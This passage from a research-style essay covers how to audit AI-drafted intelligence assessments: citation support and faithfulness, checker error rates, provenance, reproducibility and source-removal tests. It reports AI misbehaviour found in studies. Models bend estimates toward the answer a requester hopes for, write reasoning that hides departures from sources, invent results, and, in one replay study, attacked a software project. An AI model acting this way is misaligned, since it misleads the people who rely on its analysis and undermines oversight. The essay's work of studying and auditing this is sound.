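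Other tests give very different numbers, partly because they count different things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. Hirsch and colleagues measured how many of the sentences that needed a citation had an adequate one, so a missing citation counted as a failure. Three leading open-source systems scored 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. The second sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of documents. The third, which ran on a small model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

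In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that most models almost always cited papers that existed. Of the real papers that DeepSeek-V4 cited, 41% supported the claim, 46% supported part of it and 13% were the wrong paper. The models that judged these citations read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the rest of the paper.

There is little evidence from intelligence work itself. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it from end to end in an open-source intelligence system. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favorable conditions that others could not reproduce. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit still asks how anyone could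 verify that a model's summaries can be traced to their sources, as Directive 203 requires. To learn its own error rate, an agency will probably have to measure it on its own reports.

### Supported citations and used citations

A citation can pass all these tests and still mislead an auditor. Suppose a model learned from news articles during training that a state usually moves its missiles at night. It writes this in the draft, then finds a retrieved report that agrees and cites it. The report supports the sentence but did not influence it. If the report later proves false, an auditor will wrongly conclude that the sentence depended on it, and the record will not show the articles that did shape the sentence.

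*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that covers both properties. A citation is faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. To look for citations that failed the last condition, the researchers had Command R+, a model built to give cited answers, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words of each answer into a passage that the model had not cited for those words, and ran the question again. If a model cites what it uses, the addition should not change its citations. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

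These figures lacked a control, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, pointed out. A model might cite the altered passage even without the added words, so they measured how often that happened and subtracted it:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage, words added) − P(cites the passage, words absent)

The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Khan and Bhuyan found that the model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the added words, but 100% of the time without them, since they had picked those passages because the model cited them. The earlier figure of 55% may have a similar flaw. For relevant passages that the model had ignored, it never cited them without the added words, and adding the words led it to cite them in 9% to 15% of cases on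 three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set of web questions.

In one of these cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

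Khan and Bhuyan tested small models, with seven billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to mislead. But three versions of the model that other teams had trained further, with rewards for correct answers, still shifted their citations about as often as the original. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points.

Neither experiment gives the total share of unused citations. The added words reveal a model that matches citations to wording, but a citation that stays in place may also be an afterthought. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss that looked inside a model and found that the decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the passage is the source of the statement. Neither a person nor a program can therefore tell from the finished text alone whether the model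 used a source. The auditor has to change the inputs and compare the results, for instance by rerunning the analysis without the source (a source-removal test).

Human authors also attach sources after writing, as the dates showed for the Steele dossier in the Russia assessment. If an analyst opened a report before writing but may have ignored it, the dates don't help, and the auditor can only ask the analyst whether the report was used. If an AI pipeline was stored, the auditor can rerun it without the report and see whether the output changes.

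### How reliable the checkers are

A checker is usually a language model too, so it also needs testing. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models using a long report on 25 subjects. The researchers had altered about 60% of the report's claims, introducing errors such as wrong dates, reversed causes and half-truths. Each model judged whether the source supported the claim in 624 pairs, and the researchers compared the verdicts with labels that a panel of six models had proposed and a person had reviewed.

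The checkers rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the sound citations, depending on the model. The most expensive checker cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, yet the differences in overall performance on factual support were within the margin of error. The results come from a single, deliberately difficult document with only about 115 sound citations, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary drafts.

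False rejections probably also inflated the error rates for research tools to some degree, because language models did most of that scoring. If 90% of a tool's citations were sound, and the checker rejected all the bad ones but also 30% of the sound ones, the measured share of sound citations would be only 63%. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their checker by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, which helps but doesn't rule out errors.

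Adjusting a checker to reduce one kind of error tends to increase another. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested a stricter prompt that made models check legal citations against the specific page. The models caught more bad citations, but their false alarm rate rose by 1 to 25 percentage points. Combining several checkers doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), checkers draw the line between adequate and inadequate support in different places, and a majority vote among them is no more grounded in the truth than the individual checkers are. The paper recommends measuring checkers against cases that people have labeled.

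People do not always agree on such labels. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, two annotators each assigned one of six labels to the same 50 sentences, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The automated method matched the final label 76% of the time, for a kappa of 0.62. On this task, the machine was slightly less reliable than a trained person.

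*GANDR* reports similar performance on legal claims. Its checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators thought needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were justified. The sample contained equal numbers of claims from each of the checker's four verdicts, so the checker had flagged three-quarters of them. In an ordinary draft, where most claims are sound, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

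Automatic checks can fail even at the simpler task of determining whether a reference exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that its automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not distinguish an invented work from a real one missing from its databases. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested 13 tools, which wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of real references. It concluded that false alarms limit the tools' usefulness more than missed errors do, because a person has to check every flag.

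Suppose the missile draft contains 60 claim–source pairs, 6 of them unsupported. The checker catches 5 of the 6 and wrongly flags 5 of the 54 sound pairs. The reviewer reads the 10 flagged pairs, corrects five errors and dismisses five false alarms. One error remains among the 50 unread pairs. The annotators in the study by Hirsch and colleagues needed about ten minutes for each sentence. At that pace, checking 10 pairs takes less than two hours, compared with ten hours for all 60.

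This imaginary checker wrongly flags only 9% of the sound pairs. At the rates Leung and colleagues measured, it would wrongly flag 10 to 25 of them, and the reviewer would read 15 to 30 pairs in all. That still saves at least half the work, though a reviewer who dismisses 25 false alarms may start to dismiss real errors too.

The remaining error could be harmless, or it could be in a pair that supports the main judgment. A sensible reviewer would read every pair that supports a key judgment, flagged or not, and a random sample of the rest. A sample of 10 from the 50 unflagged pairs has only a one-in-five chance of including the missed error. Over many drafts, though, the agency could use such samples to estimate how often its checker misses errors.

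### REASON and drafts written by people

The same kind of software can examine human work. In March 2023, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, called for proposals for its Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online program. The program's official page, *REASON*, compares the planned software, which comments on evidence and reasoning, to a grammar checker. The analyst writes the report and decides which comments to accept.

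Under the call, which HSToday published, the software must find relevant evidence that the draft does not use, including evidence against its judgments, and identify strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning. It must then turn these findings into comments that help the analyst improve the argument. REASON's comments, unlike structured techniques, are supposed to require no extra effort from the analyst.

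Steven Rieber, the program's manager, gave an example in DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*. An analyst finishes a draft and presses a button. The software displays an overlooked report that contradicts the draft, and the analyst lowers the stated confidence. Rieber said the problem was harder than checking grammar, because no formal rules govern evidence and logic on complex real-world questions.

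A citation checker can't find omitted evidence, because it examines only the pairs of claims and sources that the author chose to include. A draft can support every sentence and still ignore half the file. A search for contrary evidence can find the kind of omissions that the Russia reviewers had to find by hand, but only in the material the software is allowed to search. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives Curveball as an example of the failures the program should help prevent. Software with the same access as analysts outside the CIA would have missed some of the warnings about him, as those analysts did.

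IARPA planned for an independent team to test the systems. GovConWire reported that each test cycle would use about 20 challenge problems, each with an analytic question and a draft report. It described three phases, whereas DefenseScoop had earlier reported two, lasting 24 and 18 months. IARPA's page gives no results, and searches of the web and research papers found no published evaluation, so there is no public evidence yet on whether REASON's comments improve drafts.

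*GroundWork* (2026) describes a research tool of the same name that gives some idea of what such help might look like. In one scenario, an analyst writes two opposing five-year judgments about the supply of rare-earth magnets. The tool searches five public reports, retrieves passages relevant to either judgment, and fills in a grid showing how each passage bears on both. This closely resembles Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, with the tedious part automated. Much of the evidence described conditions common to both judgments, so it gave little reason to prefer either. The researchers evaluated the tool through scenarios and expert feedback, which cannot show whether analysts reach better judgments with it.

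Such tools could also fill a gap in the record of an analyst's work. If the agency keeps the tools' comments and the analyst's responses, an auditor can see that a contrary report appeared on the analyst's screen on a certain day and that the analyst dismissed it. In the Iraq case, investigators had to reconstruct such facts from interviews.

### False sources and shared origins

All these checks compare one text with another. Suppose the missile draft cites the army officer's report for the claim that crews have loaded missiles onto trucks. The checker passes the claim because the report contains it, even if the officer invented the story. The claims that rested on Curveball would have passed in the same way.

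A source history provides some of what the text lacks. It covers all of one person's reports and records what access the person had, which earlier claims proved right or wrong, what doubts the handlers raised, and whether any agency has issued a warning. Analysts had to remember the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2002 notice themselves, but software in a pipeline can attach such a warning to the source's identifier and flag every report from that person.

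An auditor can also follow the links from a source to the claims that cite it. For the discredited officer, the auditor can list every sentence in every assessment that cites him, which the agencies could not easily do for Curveball. But a source's history helps only after somebody has had doubts and recorded them. A new fabricator has no history, and a patient one may first build a good record with true but unimportant reports.

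Circular reporting is hard to detect partly because reports lack shared source identifiers. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of tracing the origin of a model's output, which also apply to intelligence reports. Marking material in advance gives explicit answers but requires changes to the system. Inferring the origin afterward works on existing material but yields only probabilities. If the case officer, the allied service and the diplomat had all attached the same source number to their reports, a simple comparison would have shown that all three came from one man.

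Without a shared number, software has to look for clues in the content, such as an unusual detail, a repeated mistake or the same facts in the same order. These clues can mislead in both directions. Two officers who attended the same briefing may give similar reports, and merging them would throw away real corroboration. One officer who speaks to three people in different languages may produce reports that look unrelated. In the missile example, merging the three reports lowers the probability of a move from 67% to 33%, so a wrong merger would do as much damage as a missed one. A match should therefore prompt a question to the services that collected the reports, and software should not discount the reports on its own.

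Those services may be unable or unwilling to answer, because they hide the identities of sources who could be killed if exposed. The case officer's report might mention "a military source with direct access", the allied service might use its own code name, and the diplomat might write only "a contact". A pipeline that receives these descriptions has three apparent sources, just as the analysts did. Even a perfect log of every later step would not show whether the three were the same person, because the identifying details were removed before the reports arrived.

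An agency could let a small office hold the true identities and tell analysts only whether two reports share a source. Even that answer can confirm that an ally is in contact with the same officer, so the ally may refuse to take part. If it does, the pipeline should record the independence of the reports as unknown. In the missile example, that leaves the probability of a move between 33% and 67%, and the draft should not call it "likely" as if the three reports had confirmed one another.

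## Rerunning queries and testing what changes the answer

An auditor who suspects that the missile draft depended on the army officer's reports can rerun the stored analysis without them and see whether the answer changes. But the auditor can't attribute a change to the missing reports without knowing how much the answer varies when the inputs stay the same. "Reproducibility" can mean three things: the same query returns the same documents, the same model and inputs return the same text, or repeated runs reach the same judgment. Each can fail for different reasons, so an agency has to store different things to reproduce each one.

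### The same documents

The search in the missile example narrowed 2,000 reports to 40. An auditor who repeats it six months later will be searching a larger collection, and newer reports may displace some of the original 40 from the results.

Many AI pipelines search by meaning instead of exact words. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and the software returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, tested how stable such searches are by running 100 queries on about 7,920 documents, adding about 1,980 more and running the queries again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 were still in the top 50, and these kept their relative order.

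The new documents took about a fifth of the places, roughly as expected, since they made up a fifth of the enlarged collection. A real collection may change less evenly. If the missiles did move, many later reports would be about missiles, and they could push out far more than eight of the original 40.

Replacing the embedding model changed the results more. Wang and colleagues ran 100 queries on the same 5,000 documents with three embedding models, and the top 50 results from any two models overlapped by only 43% to 54%. A routine software upgrade that replaces the model could therefore change the results more than months of new reporting.

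When the collection and settings stayed fixed, five runs of the searches returned the same documents in the same order, whether the software ran on ordinary processors, graphics chips or four linked computers. An agency can get this result by keeping a snapshot of the collection and the embedding model. It could also record when each report entered and left the collection, so that an auditor can rebuild the collection as it stood on a given day. The agency could keep the same snapshots for searches that human analysts run, since none of this requires an AI to write the draft.

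### The same text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. At higher settings it draws at random, so less probable tokens sometimes appear. The draws depend on a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. In principle, a recorded seed or a temperature of zero should let an auditor reproduce a draft word for word.

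Setting a language model's temperature to zero should in theory make its answers repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, described a test in which the company asked a large open model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, using the same request each time. The model produced 80 different texts, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other 8 said "New York City".

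The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server that runs a model processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at a busy hour than at a quiet one. If two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text depends on that token.

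In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across the 12 setups, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the variation in both disappeared on that test. The models that wrote out long reasoning varied most, because an early difference could affect more of the text that followed.

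According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these numerical effects are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This makes auditing harder because, if a model is nearly evenly split between "likely" and "unlikely", the most important word in the draft is also one of the most likely to change when the query is rerun.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the random draws repeatable, but preventing rounding differences requires serving software that does its additions in the same order whatever the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such software, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman then came out identical. The software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a speed test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes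 a similar option in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. An agency that runs its own models can therefore get exact repeats if it also records the chips and software versions, because a change in either can alter the arithmetic.

An agency that rents a model has less control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that vendors can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. It supplies a "system fingerprint" that helps customers notice when the system has changed, but the fingerprint can't restore the old system. The same open model can also perform differently at two providers, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), probably because they run it differently.

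Once a vendor retires a version of a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it. An auditor can still read the model's output in the log but can no longer test how the model would have responded to a different file. To keep that ability, an agency needs its own copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or a contract that requires the vendor to preserve them.

### The same judgment

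Exact repetition can also mislead an auditor. With a fixed seed, a pipeline will produce the same draft every time, even if most other seeds would have led to the opposite judgment. To learn whether the draft's judgment was typical, the auditor has to rerun the pipeline with different seeds and count how often each judgment appears.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) repeatedly gave six models a task that a manager might give a junior data analyst. The models had to combine 12 years of public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick and estimate how the rate of reappointment varied with the number of appointments. There were 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. The same settings could give different estimates, even at temperature zero. Most attempts found no clear relationship, as a human analyst had,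 but a few would have led a reader to think there was one. Much of the variation began early, when the models chose which files to include and how to treat missing names. The corresponding steps in an intelligence pipeline are filtering and extraction, which a reader of the finished assessment doesn't see.

In a larger experiment, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI analysts carry out 4,946 complete studies of three questions, with the data and the quantity to estimate held fixed. An AI auditor rejected a third of the studies for faults such as invented results. The rest still frequently reached opposite conclusions. They differed even on the direction of one effect, with some finding that people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views and others finding that they hold less consistent ones.

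Human experts also reach different conclusions from the same data. Bertran and colleagues took one of their datasets from a 2018 project in which 29 research teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Organizing dozens of human teams takes months or years, so researchers rarely do it, whereas an agency could routinely rerun an AI draft a few hundred times. These studies dealt with statistical problems, however, and nobody has published a comparable count for judgments drawn from intelligence reports.

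### Experiments on algorithms and on people

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) made a legal case for this kind of testing in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, arguing that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. They accepted that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but an investigator can run it. The investigator can take a rejected job applicant, change one feature, such as gender, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. A human manager asked the equivalent question may lie or, as research on introspection suggests, may not know the answer.

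Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the algorithm that scores applicants from the one that produced it by training on past data. People choose the training data, the information the algorithm can use and the outcome it has to predict, and each choice can introduce bias. They argue that the law should therefore require organizations to store all the components, including the training data, and to make them available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

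The central part of the argument applies to intelligence. An auditor can change one input and rerun the analysis without needing a second case or knowing what eventually happened, so the test works even on a one-time judgment.

Other parts of the argument apply less well to intelligence analysis. Kleinberg and colleagues confined it to screening decisions, such as hiring, admissions and jailing before trial. An employer makes thousands of similar decisions and later sees how the people it hired performed, so an investigator can look for patterns and check predictions. This is harder when an intelligence service judges a particular missile move, because it makes that judgment only once.

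Intelligence reports are also harder to change independently than gender and graduation year, which are separate fields on a form, because the reports refer to one another. If the auditor removes the officer's account and leaves a later report that comments on it, the model receives a file that could never have existed.

Discrimination law also lists characteristics that should not affect a decision, so an investigator who finds that gender changed the score has reason to be suspicious. But a good source should affect an intelligence assessment. If the missile judgment no longer holds without the officer as a source, the auditor has learned that it depended on him, but a person still has to decide whether he deserved that much trust.

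The storage requirement is also harder to meet for a language model. An employer can keep the personnel records used to train its hiring algorithm, but the vast collection of text used to train a language model usually stays with the vendor. An agency with its own copy of the weights can experiment on the model but still be unable to examine how the vendor built it.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes making such experiments a legal right. Someone rejected with an algorithm's help could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application to the version of the model used in the decision. In Stewart's example, changing a 58-year-old job applicant's graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score from 0.42 to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Organizations would have to keep logs for three years, and missing evidence would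 count against them.

Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithms. Among the cases that courts or regulators had resolved, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had access to evidence about the algorithm and in 1 of 11 when they did not. These figures don't show that access caused the successes, because lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain access, as Stewart acknowledges.

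In national security cases, licensed representatives would run the tests on the affected person's behalf. An intelligence assessment often has no such person, since a foreign government cannot ask to test a judgment about its missiles, so the auditor would have to start the process. The limit of 50 queries would also be too low. It suits a system that always gives the same score to the same application, but a language model's answers can vary between runs. With 50 runs split between an original and an altered file, the margin of error on the difference between their results is up to 28 percentage points.

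### Pressure from the wording of a request

An assessment should never depend on what answer the person asking hopes to get. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether that hope affects AI analysis. They used synthetic data, so they knew the correct answer.

Allen and Peterson invented five years of prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which took part in a merger. They built in price rises of 7% to 10% in three of the six departments and none in the other three. By the end of the five years, the average effect was 4.17%. A competent but simpler analysis that averaged over the whole period after the merger would find about 2%. They gave the data to 14 models with one of three requests: to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they don't. They also relabeled the hospitals as stores and repeated the experiment,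 for a total of 2,160 analyses. A language model extracted the results without seeing which request had produced each answer. A research assistant also coded 46 of the answers, and the results closely matched the model's.

Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave much lower estimates when asked to show that prices had not risen. The best-performing models generally gave higher estimates when asked to show that prices had risen. The models that were most accurate under the neutral request were often the ones whose estimates shifted most. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more defensible ways to analyze the data, and so has more ways to reach the answer the user wants. Their experiment does not test that explanation.

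The link between accuracy and instability may also depend partly on how Allen and Peterson measured instability. They divided the fall in the estimate by the neutral estimate, so a model that missed the effect under both requests would count as perfectly stable. Another objection is that someone who asks a model to "show" a result might be asking for an advocate's brief. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful analyst could present the findings charitably but should not change the estimate. That seems right for an intelligence service, whose readers will not see the request.

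The experiment by Bertran and colleagues suggests that wording does the most harm when it tells AI analysts to look for analyses that support a hypothesis. Such instructions made a large difference to the results, while describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest one. The share of studies that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the most skeptical, depending on the dataset. The AI auditor rejected many of the worst studies, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

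An agency should store the full text of every prompt, and an auditor should rerun the analysis with neutral and opposite wording, as Allen and Peterson recommend. If a prompt contained a message like the one John Brennan sent the CIA's staff during work on the Russia assessment, an auditor could delete it and compare the drafts. Human drafters can't redo their work as if they had never read the message. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute used replays to test explanations of a model's behavior. A Claude model had attacked a real software project, and the replays showed that it attacked just as often when told that its target was a real person.

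### Removing the army officer's reports

Suppose the agency stored everything needed to rerun the missile draft. The auditor runs the model 200 times on the original 40 reports, with a new seed each time, and 168 of the drafts call a move "likely". When the auditor removes the officer's three reports and runs the model another 200 times, that number falls to 74.

| File given to the model | Drafts with "likely" | Share | Margin of error (95%) |
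|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 reports | 168 of 200 | 84% | ±5 points |
| Without the officer's three reports | 74 of 200 | 37% | ±7 points |
| Difference | | 47 points | ±8 points |

For a share *p* of *n* runs, the margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.84 and *n* = 200, this gives 0.051, or 5.1 percentage points. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, √(5.1² + 6.7²) = 8.4. The true drop is therefore probably between 39 and 55 points, which is far too large for chance to explain.

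The 84% is the share of drafts in which this model, with this prompt, used the word "likely", not the probability that the missiles will move. The margins cover only random variation between runs, and more runs would shrink them without showing whether another model would have responded in the same way. They also assume that the runs are random. With a fixed seed and deterministic serving software, all 200 drafts would be identical, and the auditor would learn no more from them than from one.

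The answer might also change simply because the file is shorter. To check this, the auditor can remove three other reports of similar length. If "likely" also falls to around 40%, the judgment was fragile in general and the officer had no special effect on it.

The auditor also has to choose where to remove the three reports. Removing them from the 40 tests what the drafting model relied on. If the auditor instead removes them from the original 2,000 and repeats the search, the reports ranked forty-first to forty-third move up, which tests what the pipeline would have produced if the officer had never spoken. The two tests can give different results, for example if one of the added reports supports a move.

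The agency can't run this test on the original author, who has already read the officer's reports. It could give the full file to ten new analysts and the reduced file to ten others. Even if their answers split in the same proportions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 38 percentage points, and the result would describe the new analysts rather than the original author.

### Why removing one report at a time can miss the dependence

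An auditor who doesn't know that the three reports share a source would probably remove one report at a time. Suppose 163 of 200 drafts still call a move "likely" without the case officer's report, 165 without the allied service's, and 161 without the diplomat's. All three are within the margin of error of 168. The auditor would conclude that none of the reports mattered much, although together they changed the answer.

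This happens if the model treats a claim as established once any report makes it. With one report gone, the other two still say that crews have loaded the missiles. If the model instead counts each report as fresh confirmation, removing one changes the answer but still understates how much it depends on the officer. In the earlier calculation, the three reports raised the odds of a move from 1:4 (20%) to 8:4 (67%). Removing one report lowers the odds to 4:4 (50%), but removing all three returns them to 1:4.

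Research on AI citations has met the same difficulty. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removing passages reveals which ones a claim came from, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. Removing 64 random combinations of passages for each claim scored 0.51 on the only model with a reported figure. The scores are probably low because a model can produce the same claim from the remaining passages or from memory.

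*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) makes the same point about long documents with pictures and tables, where removing one copy of a fact may not change the answer because another copy remains. The paper also found that a benchmark for such tests had kept 68% of the single-page questions whose answer appeared once, but only 37% of those whose answer had a copy. Good results on that benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that the test works when the answer is repeated, which is when it is least reliable.

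Testing every combination of reports quickly becomes impractical. There are 220 ways to choose three of the 12 cited reports and 9,880 ways to choose three of all 40. At 200 runs each, testing all 9,880 would take almost two million drafts. Testing so many combinations would also produce many false alarms. Even if the auditor tested only the 12 cited reports, one at a time and at the usual 5% threshold, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one apparent effect when none of the reports mattered, assuming the tests were independent.

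Good provenance records help the auditor choose which reports to remove, because if they link the three reports to one source, the auditor can remove them as a group. This requires only a label marking the reports as the same officer's, not his name. If the details that could connect the reports were lost before reaching the agency, the source-removal test won't reveal the shared source, just as the original draft didn't. The auditor can still remove every report that mentions loaded missiles, which would show how much the judgment depended on that claim, but not whether the claim came from one man.

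The removal also has to be complete. The officer's information may remain in a summary written by another program, in the analyst's notes or in an earlier assessment that the search returned. It may also be in the model's weights, if the agency trained the model on its own reporting. Running the model with no reports at all is a useful check. If half of those drafts still call a move "likely", the model tends toward that answer without the reports, and removing sources can't reveal where that tendency came from.

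### The analyst who edits the draft

Reruns test the model, but the finished assessment comes from an analyst who may have rewritten the model's draft. Suppose the draft gave the move a "roughly even chance", and the analyst raised this to "likely" after a phone call with a colleague. The auditor could not learn about the call by rerunning the model.

Kleinberg and colleagues noted that decisions shared by people and algorithms have the strengths and weaknesses of both, but that with proper regulation an investigator can see exactly where a person overrode the algorithm. For an intelligence pipeline, this means keeping the model's draft, every edit and the name of the person who made it, so that an auditor knows which sentences to ask the analyst about. The investigators of the Iraq estimate lacked this information because the director of central intelligence refused to hand over its drafts.

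Stewart anticipates that an organization may defend a decision by claiming that a person reached the same conclusion independently. Stewart replies that if the algorithm influenced that person, its sensitivity to the altered input needs explaining, and if it did not, the organization should explain why it uses the algorithm. An intelligence agency can easily answer the second point, because a model's draft saves typing even if the analyst ignores its judgment, but the first point still applies. If the officer's reports determined what the draft concluded, and the draft influenced the analyst, then the officer influenced the assessment through the model, even if the analyst never read his reports.

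Sentences that the analyst did not edit are the hardest to interpret. The log may show that the analyst opened all 12 cited reports and kept the word "likely", but not whether the analyst based that judgment on the reports or had already accepted it from the draft.

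## Finding out why a model reached its judgment

An agency can store every report the drafting model received and every word it wrote, and still not know why the model chose "likely". This is the strongest argument against expecting machine analysis to be easier to audit. A source-removal test shows whether the army officer's reports changed the answer, but not how the model interpreted them, what assumptions linked them to a missile move, or what the model had already learned about such moves in training.

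### Why a model has no list of assumptions

In the 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" out of written rules. One rule might have been to raise an alert if fuel trucks reached a base and officers canceled their leave. An auditor could read that rule and object to it.

A language model has weights instead, billions of numbers that its developers adjust in small steps until the model predicts text well. Further training then rewards the kinds of answers the developers prefer. Nobody writes a rule about fuel trucks. Whatever the model has learned about them is spread across many weights that also help it write about recipes and tax law. The linchpin assumption that the trucks are there to support a move may exist only as a tendency to write "likely" more often when the reports mention trucks, not as a sentence anywhere in the model.

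In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) lists three reasons an algorithm's results can be opaque. An institution may not disclose how it uses the algorithm, the people affected may lack the expertise to follow an explanation, or the algorithm may be too complex for even experts to understand fully. An agency can deal with the first two by opening its records to inspectors and hiring some who understand the technology, but the algorithm may still be too complex for them to understand fully.

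Vaassen also defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person can't grasp what caused its results. This makes the problem more manageable, because grasping a cause doesn't require knowing the whole mechanism. Someone can understand that turning a knob raises the volume without knowing how the amplifier works. By this definition, an auditor who has removed the officer's reports and seen "likely" become rarer has already made the model less opaque. But this works only for causes the auditor can change, such as the reports and the prompt, and the model's training is much harder to change.

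### Training data as an uncited source

Suppose the model learned from thousands of news articles and memoirs about missile crises. Writers pay more attention to missiles that moved than to exercises that ended quietly, so the model may have learned that trucks and canceled leave are usually followed by a missile move. An analyst who took that pattern from a book could cite the book, and a reader could object that the book left out the exercises. The model can't cite a source for the pattern, because training changes the same weights with every document and normally keeps no record of what each document contributed.

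An agency could reduce the problem by using a fully open model such as OLMo, whose developer, AI2, publishes the training data. An auditor could then search the data for accounts of missile moves. Finding one would show only that the model could have learned the pattern from it.

Training can also lead a model to depart from the documents it is given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases where sources conflicted with what models had learned in alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers want. When GPT-4o departed from the sources, its written reasoning most often discussed how the documents were organized and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had assessed whether the sources' content was safe instead of reporting it. A reader who hadn't seen the original instruction would not have noticed. DeepSeek-V3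 did best, with 81.3% of its reasoning rated faithful. These are older models, but the differences suggest that an agency should test any model for this problem before choosing it.

A model may also have learned poor habits for judging sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models trusted a source more if it described its methods in a scientific style, whether or not its numbers made sense. On the paper's index of trust, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones. This held for all four models tested, with written reasoning on or off, so the reasoning did not correct the habit. The CIA's analysts made a similar mistake when they trusted Curveball partly because his reports were technical.

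### The hint experiments of 2025

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text were a faithful account of how the model reached its judgment, it would give the auditor information missing from the rest of the log.

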